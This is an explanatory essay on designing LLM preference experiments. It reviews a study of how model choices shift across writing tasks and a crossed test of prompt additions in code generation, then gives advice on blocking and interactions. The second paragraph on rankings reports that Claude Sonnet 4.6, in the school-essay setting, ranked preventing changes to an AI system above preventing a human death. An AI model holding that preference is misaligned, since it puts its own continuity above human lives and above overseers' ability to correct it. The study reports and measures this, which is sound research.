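In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (June 2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences depend on what it is writing. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options. The prompt presented the choice either alone or as part of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

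One experiment compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic. The models' choices differed significantly between two writing tasks in 37% of 300 comparisons, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The share was also 37% for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 10% for paraphrases and 5% for changes in temperature. All five models leaned more towards richer countries when the question stood alone than on average. A prompt with no stated task is therefore one more background, and its results may not be typical.

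The second experiment ranked 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or preventing an AI system's shutdown. The rankings were very similar across writing tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI system above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for no region in the news article, the Reddit post or the question on its own.

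Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest of the five rates was 2.47 times the lowest. This overstates the typical change between two writing tasks, which was a ratio of 1.55. The range across five noisy estimates is wider than the gap between two of them, as with the six names in *AgentFairBench*.

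Each task changes the tone, audience and point of view together, so the study can't show which of these matters. A first step would be to test all four combinations of formal or informal tone with first or third person. A formal speech, for example, has the first-person point of view of the video script and the formal tone of the news article.

### When separate gains do not add up

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) reports a fully crossed test of three common additions to prompts. The test measured whether models wrote correct code, not what they preferred, but the same arithmetic applies to preference tests. The answer format was free, JSON or XML (two ways of structuring data for software). The model had no persona, a general one or an expert one, and the prompt expressed no urgency, moderate urgency or an emergency. Five OpenAI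 models each attempted 164 programming problems once under each of the 27 combinations.

GPT-4o mini solved 73.8% of the problems with no additions. The published figures imply these separate effects:

| Addition | Change |
|---|---|
| JSON format | +5.5 points |
| Expert persona | −2.4 points |
| Moderate urgency | +8.5 points |
| Sum of the three | +11.6 points |
| All three together, as measured | −0.6 points |

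The result with all three is 12.2 points below the sum. Jadhav and colleagues describe this as a severe loss of reliability that single-factor tests would miss. However, the model solved only one problem fewer out of 164 than with the plain prompt, so most of the shortfall comes from gains that disappeared when the factors were combined.

The prediction also depends heavily on the plain prompt's score. It equals the sum of the three single-addition scores minus twice the plain score, so if chance made the plain score 3 points too low, the prediction would be 6 points too high. All eight predictions for GPT-4o mini use that same plain score, so the fact that all eight were too high is much weaker evidence than eight separate confirmations would be.

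Jadhav and colleagues call the gap a three-way interaction, but it also includes the interactions between each pair of additions. For example, JSON and urgency might conflict regardless of the persona. The data from the 27 combinations are enough to check this. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini showed no such shortfall on average, so the pattern may not apply to other models.

### Choosing a design

The choice depends on the claim the researcher wants to make:

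| Claim | Design |
|---|---|
| This edit changes the decisions of one particular product | One single-factor pair, placed in the product's full prompt |
| This factor matters across decisions of a certain kind | Single-factor pairs repeated over many backgrounds |
| The effect of this factor depends on one or two others | A crossed design with every combination of those factors |
| These are the most important of many factors | Conjoint analysis or a fractional design, followed by single-factor pairs |

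Repeated pairs are the best default for a preference test with one main factor. A program picks the other details at random, such as the term, the sums of money and whether the choice is public. It then writes two versions of each scenario, one with "your own money" and one with "a client's money". A file comparison can still confirm that nothing else differs within a pair, and the average shift between versions no longer depends on one set of background details.

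Experimenters call this blocking. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends it for comparing computer systems, with both systems run in random order under each set of conditions. As with scenarios, the analysis should treat each background as one unit.

With 1,000 backgrounds, half of which make the choice public, and one run of each version per background, the average shift towards the certain $400 in the investment example would be about 6 points. The shift would be about 12 points in pairs where the choice is public and zero where it is private. If the other details have no effect, comparing the two groups of pairs would detect this difference about three times in four.

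The researcher should specify the interactions of interest before the first run. Four factors have six possible two-way interactions and ten factors have 45, so a search through all of them will probably turn up a few that appear only by chance. The largest interaction found this way is also likely to be overestimated, so it should be measured again with fresh runs of the four versions involved.
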